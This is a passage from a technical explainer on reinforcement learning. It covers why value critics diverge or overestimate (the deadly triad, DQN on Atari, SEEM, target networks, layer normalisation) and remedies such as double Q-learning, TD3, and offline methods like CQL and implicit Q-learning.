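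The agent generates all its own data here, so the data are on-policy. Fairbank and Alonso also found divergence with TD(1), which does not bootstrap. For a fixed policy, TD(1) is ordinary gradient descent on a prediction error and converges. But with a greedy policy, every change to the critic also changes the actions, which changes the returns the critic is trained to predict. Removing one part of the deadly triad therefore does not guarantee convergence when the policy depends on the critic.

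The paper's introduction announces proofs of divergence for all the methods, but the evidence differs from one to another:

| Method | Evidence of failure |
|---|---|
| DHP | Algebra |
| DHP with full-trajectory targets | Algebra, with other constants |
| TD(0) and TD(1) | Simulation, with small random noise added to the actions |
| HDP | Makes the same update as TD(0) |
| Sarsa(0) and Sarsa(1) | Proof that they match TD(0) and TD(1) here, plus the simulations |
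| GDHP | Combines the updates of DHP and TD(0) |

Without the noise, which provides exploration, the TD methods settled on a suboptimal policy. In the simulated run for TD(0) and Sarsa(0), the weights start close to 0 and end in a limit cycle, a closed loop that they repeat indefinitely. The agent never learns the right actions. Fairbank and Alonso call this divergence, although the weights stay bounded and only fail to converge.

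The problem is artificial. The true value after the second action is −x², which is a hundred times as curved as the critic's −0.01x², and no choice of weights can correct that. Fairbank and Alonso assume that neural-network critics can fail in similar ways. In their experience, such critics often diverge under a greedy policy, but these cases are harder to analyse and reproduce. Their results also apply to a separate actor if it is flexible enough and trains to completion between critic updates.

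### The variant that converges

One method, a variant of VGL(1), did not diverge on this problem. VGL(1) belongs to value-gradient learning, or VGL(λ), a family of methods whose critics learn slopes. VGL(0) is DHP, while VGL(1) computes its target slopes from the costs along the whole trajectory and doesn't bootstrap. Plain VGL(1) also diverges, as the table shows, but the convergent variant multiplies the slope error at each step by a factor, Ω.

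With one state variable and one action, Ω is the square of the previous action's effect on the state, divided by the curvature of the estimated cost with respect to that action. When the curvature is small, a slight error in the critic's slope changes the greedy action a lot, so Ω gives that error more weight. With the constants that make plain VGL(1) diverge, Ω is 0.5 after the first action and 25 after the second.

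*An Equivalence between Adaptive Dynamic Programming with a Critic and Backpropagation* (Fairbank, Alonso and Prokhorov, 2013) proves that this update equals gradient descent on the total cost of the trajectory. Changing the critic's weights changes the greedy actions, and the update accounts for how those changes affect the cost through every later step. Gradient descent converges if the cost has a lower bound and varies smoothly with the weights, and if the steps are small enough. The proof also requires a differentiable model of the system, an unbounded range of actions, and greedy actions that change smoothly with the critic's weights. The critic can be any smooth function, including a neural network.

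On the three-step problem, the variant converged with a learning rate of 10⁻³, a thousand times the rate in the diverging runs. Adding Ω to DHP did not help, because with the constants of the DHP example, Ω is 25 after both actions and only speeds up the divergence.

This guarantee applies to the agent's behaviour. The method can stop at a local minimum of the cost, where the actions may be good even though the critic's slopes are wrong. That may be enough for choosing actions, but evaluation requires accurate values. Without bootstrapping, the method also has the delay of Monte Carlo learning.

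### Gradient corrections

For a fixed policy and a linear critic, some methods converge even with both bootstrapping and off-policy data. Full-gradient methods can do this, but they learn wrong values when transitions are random. Gradient temporal-difference (GTD) methods, which Sutton and colleagues introduced in 2008, avoid that bias. They look for weights that make the average product of error and feature zero. Because they take this average before squaring it, chance variation in single steps cancels out.

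A single step cannot supply that average, so these methods learn it with a second set of weights, v. In the variant called TDC (temporal-difference learning with gradient correction), each step makes two updates. With one feature φ, and φ′ for its value in the next state, they are

v ← v + α(δ − φv)φ

w ← w + β(δφ − γφ′φv)

The first update trains φv to predict the error δ. The second is the usual temporal-difference update minus a correction for the effect of w on the target. The learning rate β is much smaller than α, so v can keep up with changes in w.

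In the two-state example with equal updates, the average of δφ is 0.47w and the average of φ² is 2.5, so v settles at 0.47w/2.5 = 0.188w. The average of γφ′φ is 0.99 × 3 = 2.97, so the correction is 2.97 × 0.188w ≈ 0.558w. The net update to w is proportional to 0.47w − 0.558w ≈ −0.088w, so w shrinks to 0.

Convergence proofs for such methods long covered only simplified versions. Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, give the first proof that TDC with eligibility traces converges with probability one on off-policy data. An eligibility trace is a fading record of recent states, which lets each error update all of them at once. With off-policy data, the trace contains products of importance ratios, and these products can grow without limit. In the seven-state star, three consecutive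 moves to the centre give a product of 7³ = 343. Earlier work kept the calculation bounded artificially, for example by pulling the weights back whenever they left a fixed region. The new proof doesn't require this, and it allows the data to come from one continuous run instead of independent samples.

The proof applies to a linear critic and a fixed policy. It assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that the behaviour policy can take every action in every state, and that every state can eventually be reached from every other. It gives no convergence rate, so the estimates could take arbitrarily long to become accurate.

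Less is known about whether TDC converges with neural networks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces* (2025) extends TDC and a related method, GTD2, to nonlinear critics. TDC did better than GTD2 in the experiments, but there was no proof that it converges in this setting. *Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates* (2026) likewise found no earlier convergence analysis of TDC with neural networks.

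Even with linear critics, convergence can be slow or erratic. Baird's star is hard for these methods because it has more weights than it needs, so many combinations of weights give the same values. To handle such cases, *R-GTD* (2026) adds a penalty to GTD2. Over 30 runs on the star, GTD2 ended an average distance of 1.58 from the correct weights, compared with 0.73 to 0.97 for R-GTD, depending on its settings. Another recent gradient variant, proposed in *Behavior-Induced Mirror-Prox Temporal-Difference Learning for Faster Off-Policy Prediction*, oscillates on the same problem.

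Other repairs also have drawbacks. Least-squares temporal-difference learning is stable but needs about 10¹² operations per step for a critic with a million weights. A penalty that pulls the weights towards 0 can also restore convergence. In the two-state example, subtracting 0.5w from each average push would be enough. But the penalty makes the estimates wrong when the true values aren't 0.

Practitioners rarely use GTD or TDC, because the second set of weights doubles the number of parameters and adds a second learning rate to tune. Plain temporal-difference learning takes less computation and is easier to implement. According to the 2025 paper on reversible chains, it also works well in many settings, despite the examples in which it diverges.

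## Do neural-network critics diverge in practice, and what prevents it?

Neural-network critics do diverge in practice, but more often their estimates become inflated and stay bounded. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts that the counterexamples of the 1990s led most researchers to stay with linear critics for some time. Then DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) learned to play many Atari 2600 video games. DQN trains a neural network by Q-learning on records drawn at random from its own earlier play (experience replay). It combines all three parts of the deadly triad, so its success needed explaining.

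### Inflated estimates on Atari

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) ran 336 versions of DQN three times on each of 57 games, for about 20 million frames per run. The versions differed in their targets, their network size and how they drew records from memory. All rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. The researchers called estimates beyond that limit "soft divergence".

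In plain Q-learning, which takes its targets from the same network it is training, 61% of runs exceeded the limit. Estimates often rose above a million but typically fell back below 100. No run produced an undefined number, which the researchers used as the sign of unbounded growth. A run whose estimates were still climbing at its last frame would also have passed that test.

The rate of soft divergence in plain Q-learning depended on the settings:

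| Change | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|
| From 1-step to 10-step targets | 94% → 21% |
| From small to larger networks | 53% → 67% |
| From uniform to prioritised replay | 52% → 77% |

Prioritised replay draws records with large temporal-difference errors more often, which moves the data further from what the current policy would produce. Larger networks diverged more often, which surprised the researchers, who had expected them to behave more like tables. The larger networks still played better. Runs with soft divergence mostly scored worse than others, but some played reasonably well with estimates around 1,000, apparently because the estimates still ranked the actions roughly correctly.

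Van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall in the two-state example by adding a second weight, u, so that the estimates become w(1 + u) and w(2 + u). The estimates grow at first, as before, but the updates also raise u, and raise it faster as w grows. With γ = 0.99 and u = 48, the features are 49 and 50, so an update at state 1 moves both estimates almost equally. On average, the updates then lower w, and the estimates shrink towards 0. A neural network can also change its features during training, though the Atari experiments do not establish that this is why their estimates recovered.

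### How an update at one state moves the others

Each update changes weights that all states share, so an update at x can also move the estimate at another input x′. For a small update, the size of that move is proportional to k(x, x′), the sum over all weights of the product of the two estimates' slopes with respect to each weight. If the target for x uses the estimate at x′, a small update at x raises the estimate there in proportion to k(x, x) and the target in proportion to γk(x, x′). The error grows if the target moves further than the estimate, as it does at state 1 in the original two-state example, where the target moves 1.98 times as far.

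Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, used this kind of approximation to ask when an update brings a network's estimates closer to the right ones. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, turned it into a forecast for offline training, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try anything new. They compute k for all recorded inputs X, and between these and the inputs X* that supply the targets. Each X* combines a next state with the action that the critic currently rates highest there. The matrix

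A = γk(X*, X) − k(X, X)

describes how one round of updates changes all the errors. If it has an eigenvalue with a positive real part, the errors grow. Yue and colleagues call the largest eigenvalue the self-excite eigenvalue measure, or SEEM. For the two-state example with equal updates, it is 0.94.

On simulated robot tasks, a positive SEEM coincided with estimates that eventually exceeded a million. The theory predicts that in a two-layer network trained by plain gradient descent, the inverse of the estimate falls linearly and reaches zero at a definite step. A line fitted to steps 450 to 500 reached zero at step 605, and the network broke down there. Growth is slower with Adam, the optimiser most practitioners use. With it, a three-layer critic's estimates grow with the cube of training time.

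Yue and colleagues trace the growth to the way ordinary networks extrapolate. Such a network is nearly linear for large inputs, so a small change close to the data becomes a large change far away. In one two-layer network, an update at the point (0.1, 0.2) moved the estimate at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much. During offline training, the critic's estimates become highest for extreme actions, and if the dataset contains no such actions, nothing corrects those estimates.

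### Slower and longer targets

A target network is a slower-changing copy of the critic that supplies the estimates used in the targets. DQN copies the trained weights into it at intervals, which were every 2,500 agent actions, or 625 updates, in the Atari study. Many actor-critic methods instead move the copy's weights a small fraction of the way toward the trained weights, such as 0.5%, after every update. Either way, an update that accidentally raises the estimate for the next state does not immediately raise the target. Among Atari runs that used double Q-learning, a correction for overestimation, soft divergence occurred in about 10% of runs where a target network supplied the estimates and 33% of runs where it did not.

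A target network can also delay divergence without preventing it. In the original two-state example, w grew 99-fold in 100 updates. With a fresh copy every 100 updates, the same growth takes about 2,700 updates, but w still diverges. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) proves that copying the target rarely enough, or averaging it slowly enough, makes linear Q-learning converge under certain eigenvalue conditions. The two-state example cannot meet those conditions, because w keeps growing however rarely the target is copied.

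Updating the target network only periodically slows learning. With one-step targets and separate estimates for every state, each copy extends a reward's effect on the estimates back by one state. At one copy every 2,500 actions, a reward 100 steps away would take 250,000 actions to affect the starting state's estimate. A network that generalises well can learn faster.

Longer targets reduce bootstrapping, so errors pass through fewer backups, as on the combination lock. However, they are noisier and depend on the recorded actions for several steps instead of one.

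### Normalisation

Layer normalisation rescales a layer's outputs separately for each input to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Outputs of 1, 2 and 3 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do outputs of 10, 20 and 30. The normalised outputs therefore cannot keep growing as inputs move further from the data.

If the feature vectors have the same norm for every input and training changes only the last layer, k(x, x′) cannot exceed k(x, x). Because γ is below 1, an update at x then moves the estimate further than its target. But this argument covers only one record at a time. For example, two records may lead to the same next state, with each update adding 1 to its own record's estimate, nothing to the other's and 0.7 to the next state's. Together the updates raise the next state's estimate by 1.4, so the targets can rise more than the estimates, and both errors can grow if the data contain no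 record that starts from that next state.

Layer normalisation often prevents divergence. On an offline walking task, Yue and colleagues found that it kept SEEM low and the estimates stable. Weight normalisation, which separates the length of each unit's weights from their direction, also reduced the growth, but by less. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, and weight decay, which pulls weights towards 0, made little difference.

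Layer normalisation can also replace the stricter remedy of keeping the policy close to the recorded actions. On a large maze with poor data, the Diffusion-QL method did well at first under a weak constraint to those actions, but then its value estimates diverged and its score fell to zero. Under a strong constraint, it never got out of the maze. With the weak constraint and a normalised critic, it stayed stable, and its average score over six mazes rose from 29.6 to 80.8. On ordinary locomotion tasks, normalisation changed little when all the data was used, but with only 1% of the data it raised one method's total score over nine tasks from about 50 to 300.

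Batch normalisation is riskier because it uses the mean and spread of a whole training batch. The critic trains on recorded actions, while its targets use the current policy's actions, and the two can have different statistics. In Yue and colleagues' test, the estimates oscillated strongly. *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) found that batch normalisation could improve on the unnormalised method or do much worse, depending on whether one training step used stored averages or the current batch's statistics. Most of this research concerns off-policy methods, and *Mode-Dependent Rectification for Stable PPO Training* (2026) describes the on-policy results as mixed.

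*What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the actor needs normalisation as well as the critic. In residual reinforcement learning, a trained robot policy stays fixed while the agent learns a small correction to that policy's actions, often scaled by 0.1. An ordinary critic's value estimates hardly respond to such a small part of its input. On a peg-insertion task, layer normalisation roughly doubled the critic's sensitivity to the correction, and the robot learned faster. Normalising the actor did not improve the results and may have made them slightly worse.

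Ma and colleagues used normalisation to correct low sensitivity, so their comparison provides little evidence about divergence. *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives more direct evidence. In its experiments, normalising only the actor slowed the growth of the value estimates, while scaling the critic's training by the spread of the values in each batch stopped it. That scaling does not change the correct solution.

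Ma and colleagues found that the critic diverged when training started without any transitions from the fixed policy. The gap between its estimates and Monte Carlo returns shrank briefly, then grew quickly. When they first collected transitions with the fixed policy (20,000 by default), the gap shrank quickly and stayed small.

### Updates per sample

The update-to-data ratio is the number of critic updates per step in the environment. Raising it is a standard way to learn more from each step, which matters when steps are hard to collect, as on a real robot. But the extra updates also create more chances for the critic's estimates for untried actions to inflate before new experience can correct them.

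Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, studied this in 612 training runs on five simulated bodies. Most used soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method that also rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied. The critics had two layers of 2,048 units and no normalisation, a deliberate stress test. A guard stopped any run whose critic loss passed 10⁸ or whose average absolute estimate, |Q|, passed 10⁶. Within 30,000 steps it stopped these shares of the runs on two of the bodies:

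| Updates per step | Walker2d (two-legged) | Ant (four-legged) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 6 |
| 4 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| 8 | 8 of 8 | 3 of 6 |
| 16 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 8 |

At higher ratios, critics failed after fewer updates, not just in less time. Among the Walker2d runs that the guard stopped, the median number of updates before failure was about 220,000 at a ratio of 4 (counting longer runs) and about 90,000 at a ratio of 16. Limiting the size of each gradient did not prevent the failures.

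A lower ratio avoids the problem but slows learning per step. Smaller networks may also help. None of 24 Walker2d runs failed within 40,000 steps at a ratio of 16 with 256 units per layer and smaller batches, but this test changed the actor, the critic and the batch size together.

Layer normalisation prevented divergence at a ratio of 4. Bu and colleagues trained 32 pairs of Walker2d agents for up to 80,000 steps, with layer normalisation in the critic of only one agent in each pair. The guard stopped 17 of the runs without normalisation and none of the runs with it. But in the 15 pairs where both runs survived, the median return near the end was lower with normalisation (85) than without it (252). These runs were short and had low returns, so they are weak evidence about fully trained agents.

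### Loss of rank and growing estimates

High ratios also damage a network's features. Effective rank measures how many independent directions the features use, and a unit is dormant if its output is close to zero for every input in a test batch. Researchers often treat falling rank, dormant units and growing estimates as signs of a single problem, called "loss of plasticity".

Bu and colleagues found that agents can keep learning with badly damaged features. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, more than three quarters of the critic's units were dormant at a ratio of 16, and its effective rank had fallen by about two thirds. Yet |Q| stayed in the hundreds, returns kept rising through 60,000 steps, and the guard stopped none of the runs. In six pairs of runs, resetting the critic every 8,000 steps raised the median final return from 506 to 1,229.

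Most of that fall in rank happened as learning began. On Walker2d and Ant, the rank kept falling as |Q| grew, and this later fall predicted failure about as well as early growth in |Q| did. The study therefore separates dormant units from divergence, but it does not separate continuing rank loss from divergence.

Garbers (2026), in *Gauging, Measuring, and Controlling Critic Complexity in Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, measured a rank-like property of the critic's weights instead of its features. Across 360 runs, lower values of this measure were associated with higher returns for TD3, an off-policy method, but hardly at all for PPO, an on-policy one. Lowering the measure improved TD3's returns on HalfCheetah but not on two other simulated robots, though each setting had only two runs. A low rank alone is therefore a poor reason to stop a run.

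### An early warning

At a ratio of 4, the guard stopped 31 of 64 Walker2d runs and 11 of 32 Ant runs within 80,000 steps, although the runs in each environment differed only in their random seeds. Bu and colleagues measured how fast the logarithm of |Q| rose between steps 5,000 and 15,000, long before any run failed. On Walker2d, |Q| typically still had to grow 122-fold before the guard would stop the run.

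The researchers scored each run with a forecast fitted to the other runs. Between a run that the guard later stopped and one that it did not, the forecast gave the stopped run the higher risk 78% of the time on Walker2d and 98% on Ant. Chance would give 50%, and the share of dormant units did no better. The Walker2d figure was only 63% for the 32 runs collected after the researchers had fixed the measurement window.

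Stopping runs with fast early growth saved about 10% of the Walker2d computation. On 21 new seeds, it saved a quarter of what perfect foresight would have saved. But setting the threshold took 64 complete runs, and it would take 584 more runs to save as much computation as those 64 used. The threshold also depends on the task. The Ant threshold stopped 57 of 64 Walker2d runs and wasted computation. For TD3, the forecast was no better than chance.

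The case that growing estimates are irreversible is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The guard ends a run when it intervenes, so it is unknown whether the critic would have recovered. The guard stopped four of the eight Ant runs that were extended to 200,000 steps. In the other four, |Q| peaked between about 8,000 and 70,000 and then fell more than tenfold, though it was rising again in three by the end. On Atari, estimates above 10⁶ often came back down, but a guard set at that threshold would have stopped those runs first.

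### Explanations that come after the fact

The early warning ranks runs by risk but doesn't explain why estimates grow faster with one seed than with another. SEEM explains the growth better, but only once the policy's preferred actions and the pattern of influence between states have settled. Yue and colleagues saw both settle in all their tasks but do not know why. Their theory also doesn't cover target networks or online training, where new data keeps changing the pattern.

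Liu and colleagues plot the error of adaptive critics, which are used in control engineering, around the critics' final weights. They use these plots to measure how steeply the error rises, how wide the low-error region is and how much the slope varies with direction. By default, the plots use fixed states and targets from the last episode, so an engineer can draw them only after the run ends.

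## Why do critics overestimate?

A critic's estimates can stay bounded and still be too high, because the agent treats the largest of several noisy estimates as the true value. *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thrun and Schwartz, 1993) identified this overestimation bias as a main cause of the failures researchers had when combining reinforcement learning with neural networks.

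### The largest of ten noisy estimates

Suppose a state has ten actions, each with a true value of 0. The critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so each estimate is right on average. But the largest estimate is positive unless all ten errors are negative, which happens once in 1,024 cases.

The largest error is below x only if all ten errors are, which has probability Φ(x)^10, where Φ(x) is the probability that a single error is below x. The median of the largest error is about 1.50 and its mean is 1.54, so the critic overestimates the state's value by 1.54 on average.

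The bias is 0.56 with two actions and 2.51 with a hundred. It shrinks when the actions differ clearly in value. If one of two actions is better by 3, the bias is only about 0.01, because noise rarely changes which estimate is larger.

Thrun and Schwartz showed that if errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε, a target can be too high by up to γε(m − 1)/(m + 1), where m is the number of actions (recounted in van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015, *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*). With ten actions, ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 0.81.

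Overestimation doesn't require random errors. Van Hasselt and colleagues consider m actions of equal true value, with estimation errors that add up to zero and have a mean square of C. They prove that the largest estimate is at least √(C/(m − 1)) too high. For ten actions and C = 1, this minimum is 1/3, and it occurs when nine estimates are 1/3 too high and one is 3 too low.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" also fitted a separate polynomial to the values of each of ten equally good actions, using exact values at a few states. At almost every state, the highest of the ten estimates was above the true value. A more flexible polynomial matched every sample but overestimated more between the samples, so a larger network won't reliably prevent overestimation.

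### From one state to the rest

Overestimation can change the agent's choices because it is larger in states with many similar actions and noisy estimates. An equal bias in every state would often leave those choices unchanged. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 and stop, or enter a room with the ten worthless actions above. With γ = 0.99, it values the room at 0.99 × 1.54 = 1.52 on average, so it usually gives up the reward.

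Bootstrapping passes the bias on to earlier states. If every state on a long path has ten such actions with their own lasting errors, each backup adds 1.54 to the bias, and the total approaches 1.54/(1 − γ), which is 154 when γ = 0.99.

Van Hasselt and colleagues found that DQN overestimated the value of its own policy in all 49 Atari games they tested. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its scores fell as its estimates rose. In Pong, however, it played optimally despite slight overestimation.

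### Why an actor finds the same errors

When actions are continuous, many agents use an actor that changes its action in whichever direction raises the critic's estimate, rather than computing a maximum over all actions. Suppose every action a is truly worth 0 and the critic's estimate is sin(3a). The errors average to zero over the range of actions, but an actor that starts at a = 0 moves to a = 0.52, where the critic overestimates the value by 1.

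*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) proves that critics overestimate under mild conditions. The proof compares a small step of the actor along the slope of the critic's estimate with an equally small step along the slope of the true value. The first step leads to a policy with the higher estimate, and the second to a policy with the higher true value. So if the critic does not underestimate the second policy on average, it overestimates the first, which is the one the agent follows. The bias from one step may be tiny, but it can build up because the actor takes many steps and the critic learns from targets that include the overestimated actions.

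DDPG, a widely used actor-critic method, overestimated returns on two simulated robots, one walking and one hopping. Its estimates, averaged over 10,000 states, were clearly above the average returns from 1,000 runs of its policy.

When an agent minimises a cost, its critic underestimates instead. The smallest of the ten noisy estimates averages −1.54, so a critic that predicts safety costs makes dangerous actions look safer than they are. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) reports this underestimation in two established methods and links it to violations of their safety limits.

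### Choosing with one estimate, evaluating with another

Hado van Hasselt proposed double Q-learning in 2010. The agent keeps two sets of estimates and trains them on different experience. To build a target, it picks the best action according to one set and takes that action's value from the other. In the ten-action example, the second set's error doesn't influence the choice of action, so it averages zero.

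Double Q-learning can still underestimate the best action. Take two actions worth 1 and 0, again with errors of standard deviation 1. The larger estimate averages 1.20. An agent using the first set of estimates picks the worse action 24% of the time, so the second set's estimate for the picked action averages 0.76. This is the correct average value of the agent's picks, but it is below the best action's value of 1.

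Double DQN uses the current network to pick the action and the target network, an older copy, to evaluate it, which adds almost no computation. In van Hasselt and colleagues' tests on 49 games, this raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7% of a human tester's. It also made learning much steadier, which suggests that overestimation causes part of the instability in DQN.

Double DQN's two networks make similar errors because one is a copy of the other. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found in *Deep Double Q-learning* that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games. They trained two sets of estimates that shared all but the last layer of a network. This reduced overestimation in 42 games, improved performance in 47, and raised the aggregate score by 31%.

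Using two fully separate networks reduced the estimates further, often to below the true values, but raised the score by only 23%. When each network also had its own store of experience, the estimates fell again and performance dropped substantially. Reducing overestimation therefore did not always improve play, since each network also had less data to learn from.

### The smaller of two critics

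Double DQN helps little when there is a separate actor, because the actor changes slowly and the current and older critics stay very similar. Fujimoto and colleagues also tried two actors with two critics, where each critic evaluated the actions of the other critic's actor. This worked better, but some overestimation remained because the critics were trained on the same data and on each other's estimates.

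Their method, TD3, uses the smaller of two critics' estimates in every target:

y = r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′))

SAC, a method described earlier, now usually does the same. The smaller estimate can be too low or too high, depending on how the agent chooses the action. If both critics have independent errors of standard deviation 1 and every action is worth 0, the average errors are:

| How the agent chooses the action | Average of the smaller estimate |
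|---|---|
| Without regard to the estimates | −0.56 |
| Best of ten by the first critic | −0.05 |
| Best of ten by the smaller estimate | +0.67 |

The second row is closest to TD3, because TD3's actor learns from the first critic alone. An actor that has barely begun to exploit the critic's errors is closer to the first row. If each backup added −0.56, the total would approach −56 at γ = 0.99.

Fujimoto and colleagues prefer underestimation because the actor avoids actions with low estimates, so those errors spread less. But the agent may also avoid a good action it has undervalued, and then never collect the experience that would correct the estimate.

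The underestimation grows with the critics' disagreement, because the smaller of two numbers equals their average minus half the gap between them. With estimates of 10 and 14, the target uses 10, which is 2 below the average. In training where an adversary disturbs the agent, the disturbances increase the critics' disagreement. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a penalty on the squared gap between them. Critics that agree can still be wrong, though, because the gap doesn't measure errors that both share.

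### Matching pessimism to uncertainty

Taking the smaller of two estimates doesn't let the designer directly control how pessimistic the result is. Several methods from 2026 instead subtract an amount that depends on the critic's uncertainty.

Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, uses a single critic that predicts both the average μ and the standard deviation σ of its one-step targets. Both the targets and the actor use μ − βσ, where β sets the pessimism. Özalp trained agents with five values of β, using five random seeds for each task. The table gives the final scores on four of the nine tasks, averaged over the middle half of the results:

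| Task | β = 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 1,132 | 1,309 | 2,643 | 3,318 | 3,364 |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 5,264 | 7,083 | 6,907 | 6,246 | 4,834 |
| Humanoid | 5,624 | 8,407 | 8,278 | 7,587 | 6,931 |
| LunarLander (spacecraft) | 266 | 264 | 157 | 14 | −78 |

The value of β that worked best for Hopper made the lander fail. The estimates tended to be too high on tasks where low β did badly, and too low on tasks where high β did badly. With β chosen by hand for each task, the method did better on eight of nine tasks than a similar one that used the smaller of two critics' estimates. Choosing β by hand favours the method, because a user with a new task would first have to find β.

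This kind of pessimism also changes the agent's objective. Because σ includes the environment's own randomness, the agent learns to avoid risky actions even when their average return is good. In a small navigation task, Özalp's agents made wider detours around a danger zone as β rose, but with only one run per setting.

*Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) also scales the penalty to the critic's predicted spread, but multiplies it by a random factor at each use. With the same setting for all six tasks in a standard set, the method averaged a return of 5,792, compared with 4,127 for SAC and 4,358 for TD3. It also gives uncertain samples less weight in training, so pessimism accounts for only part of the gain.

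One of their tests suggests that overestimation can even help. When they added a bonus of about 1 to 2% of the rewards during training, SAC did worse on two robots but better on Hopper, perhaps because the inflated estimates led it to explore more.

*CARE-VI* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses two critics to rank candidate actions and a third to evaluate the chosen one. The less the critics agree, the less the result changes the target. The method was added to SAC, TD3 and TD7 (a successor to TD3) on four tasks, and it had the highest average return in all 12 combinations of algorithm and task. Each combination had only three seeds, and some leads were small. With TD7 on Ant, for example, the method scored 8,512 and the next best scored 8,487.

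A simpler test by Zou and colleagues separates biased value estimates from poor action choices. They set the true value of action a to 1 − a² and made the critic overrate actions near 0.55. When the same estimate both chose and valued the action, the bias accumulated over 120 backups. A separate evaluator kept the bias near zero, but the chosen actions were just as bad. They improved only when the ranking of actions also penalised disagreement between critics.

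### When the agent cannot try the action

An agent that collects its own data can correct some of its overestimates. If it overrates an action, it tries the action, receives less reward than it expected and lowers its estimate. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset can't test its estimates this way.

Suppose the data from a certain state contain only actions A and B, and the critic correctly values them at 1 and 0.8. Action C is truly worth 0, but the network estimates it at 1.5. Q-learning uses the highest estimate, so 1.5 enters the target for every transition into this state. This is called extrapolation error, and a single bad estimate is enough to cause it. More data from the same behaviour policy would not help, because C would still be missing.

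Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) demonstrated this overestimation in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. They trained one DDPG agent in the usual way and a second only on records from the first. They tried three kinds of data: everything the first agent recorded while training with extra random exploration, records that both agents used while the first was still learning, and records of a fully trained agent acting without randomness.

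The second agent did worse than the first in all three cases, even when both learned from the same records at the same time with the same algorithm. When the second agent learned from the expert's records, it soon chose actions that the expert never took, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn.

### Staying near the recorded actions

A policy constraint keeps the agent's actions close to those in the data. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup trained a generative model to propose actions like those recorded in similar states. Their agent adjusts the proposals slightly and takes the one the critic rates highest, so it would rarely consider C. Fujimoto and Shixiang Gu published a simpler method in 2021, which penalizes the actor for the squared distance between its action and the recorded one.

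### Lowering the value of other actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, changes the critic instead. It adds a penalty to the usual squared error:

c × (average Q over the policy's actions − average Q over the recorded actions)

The constant c sets the strength of the penalty. Minimising the penalty lowers the estimates for actions that the policy prefers and raises them for actions in the data. A common variant replaces the first average with a smooth maximum over all actions.

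With a separate estimate for every action, the result has a simple form. Let π(a) be the probability that the policy takes action a and μ(a) the share of records in that state that contain it. Setting the slope of the combined error to zero gives

Q(a) = target − c (π(a)/μ(a) − 1)

An action's estimate falls if the policy takes it more often than it appears in the data, and rises if the policy takes it less often. For an action such as C, with μ(a) = 0, the penalty would lower the estimate without limit if the policy had any chance of taking it. A neural network limits this fall, because its estimates for different actions are linked. Kumar and colleagues prove that if c is large enough, then with high probability the policy's estimated value is no higher than its true value.

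### Good actions that are rare in the data

Both remedies can reject an action because it is rare, even if it is good. Suppose 90% of the records contain action A, worth 1, and 10% contain action B, worth 1.5. Each action ends the run. With c = 0.1, CQL gives these estimates:

- **Always A:** 1 − 0.1 × (1/0.9 − 1) = 0.99
- **Always B:** 1.5 − 0.1 × (1/0.1 − 1) = 0.60

CQL therefore ranks always taking A above always taking B for any c above about 0.056. Among policies that mix the two, CQL gives the highest estimate to a policy that takes B about a third of the time, whose true value is 1.16. The penalty depends on B's share of the records, not on how many there are, so it would be the same with 100,000 records of B among a million unless the designer lowered c.

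One response is to allow any action that occurs in the data, however rarely. Kumar and colleagues proposed such a constraint in 2019, and it would let an agent take B every time. But the method has to estimate which actions the data support, and this is hard when actions are continuous and few records come from similar states.

Implicit Q-learning, which Ilya Kostrikov, Ashvin Nair and Sergey Levine introduced in 2021, never evaluates the critic on unrecorded actions. It estimates a state's value from the recorded actions but gives more weight to errors where an action's value is above the estimate. In the example, equal weights give the ordinary average, 1.05. Weighting those errors nine times as heavily gives 1.25, and 99 times as heavily gives 1.46. As the weight grows, the estimate approaches the maximum over recorded actions and becomes more prone to the bias of taking a maximum.

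Another method penalises uncertainty instead of rarity by taking the smallest estimate from a large group of critics. If many records of B bring the critics' estimates close together, the penalty almost disappears. Gaon An and colleagues showed in 2021 that this can work well on simulated robots, but the plain version needed as many as 500 critics for one robot. The method also depends on the critics' estimates differing for actions missing from the data, and critics trained on the same records may all make the same mistake.

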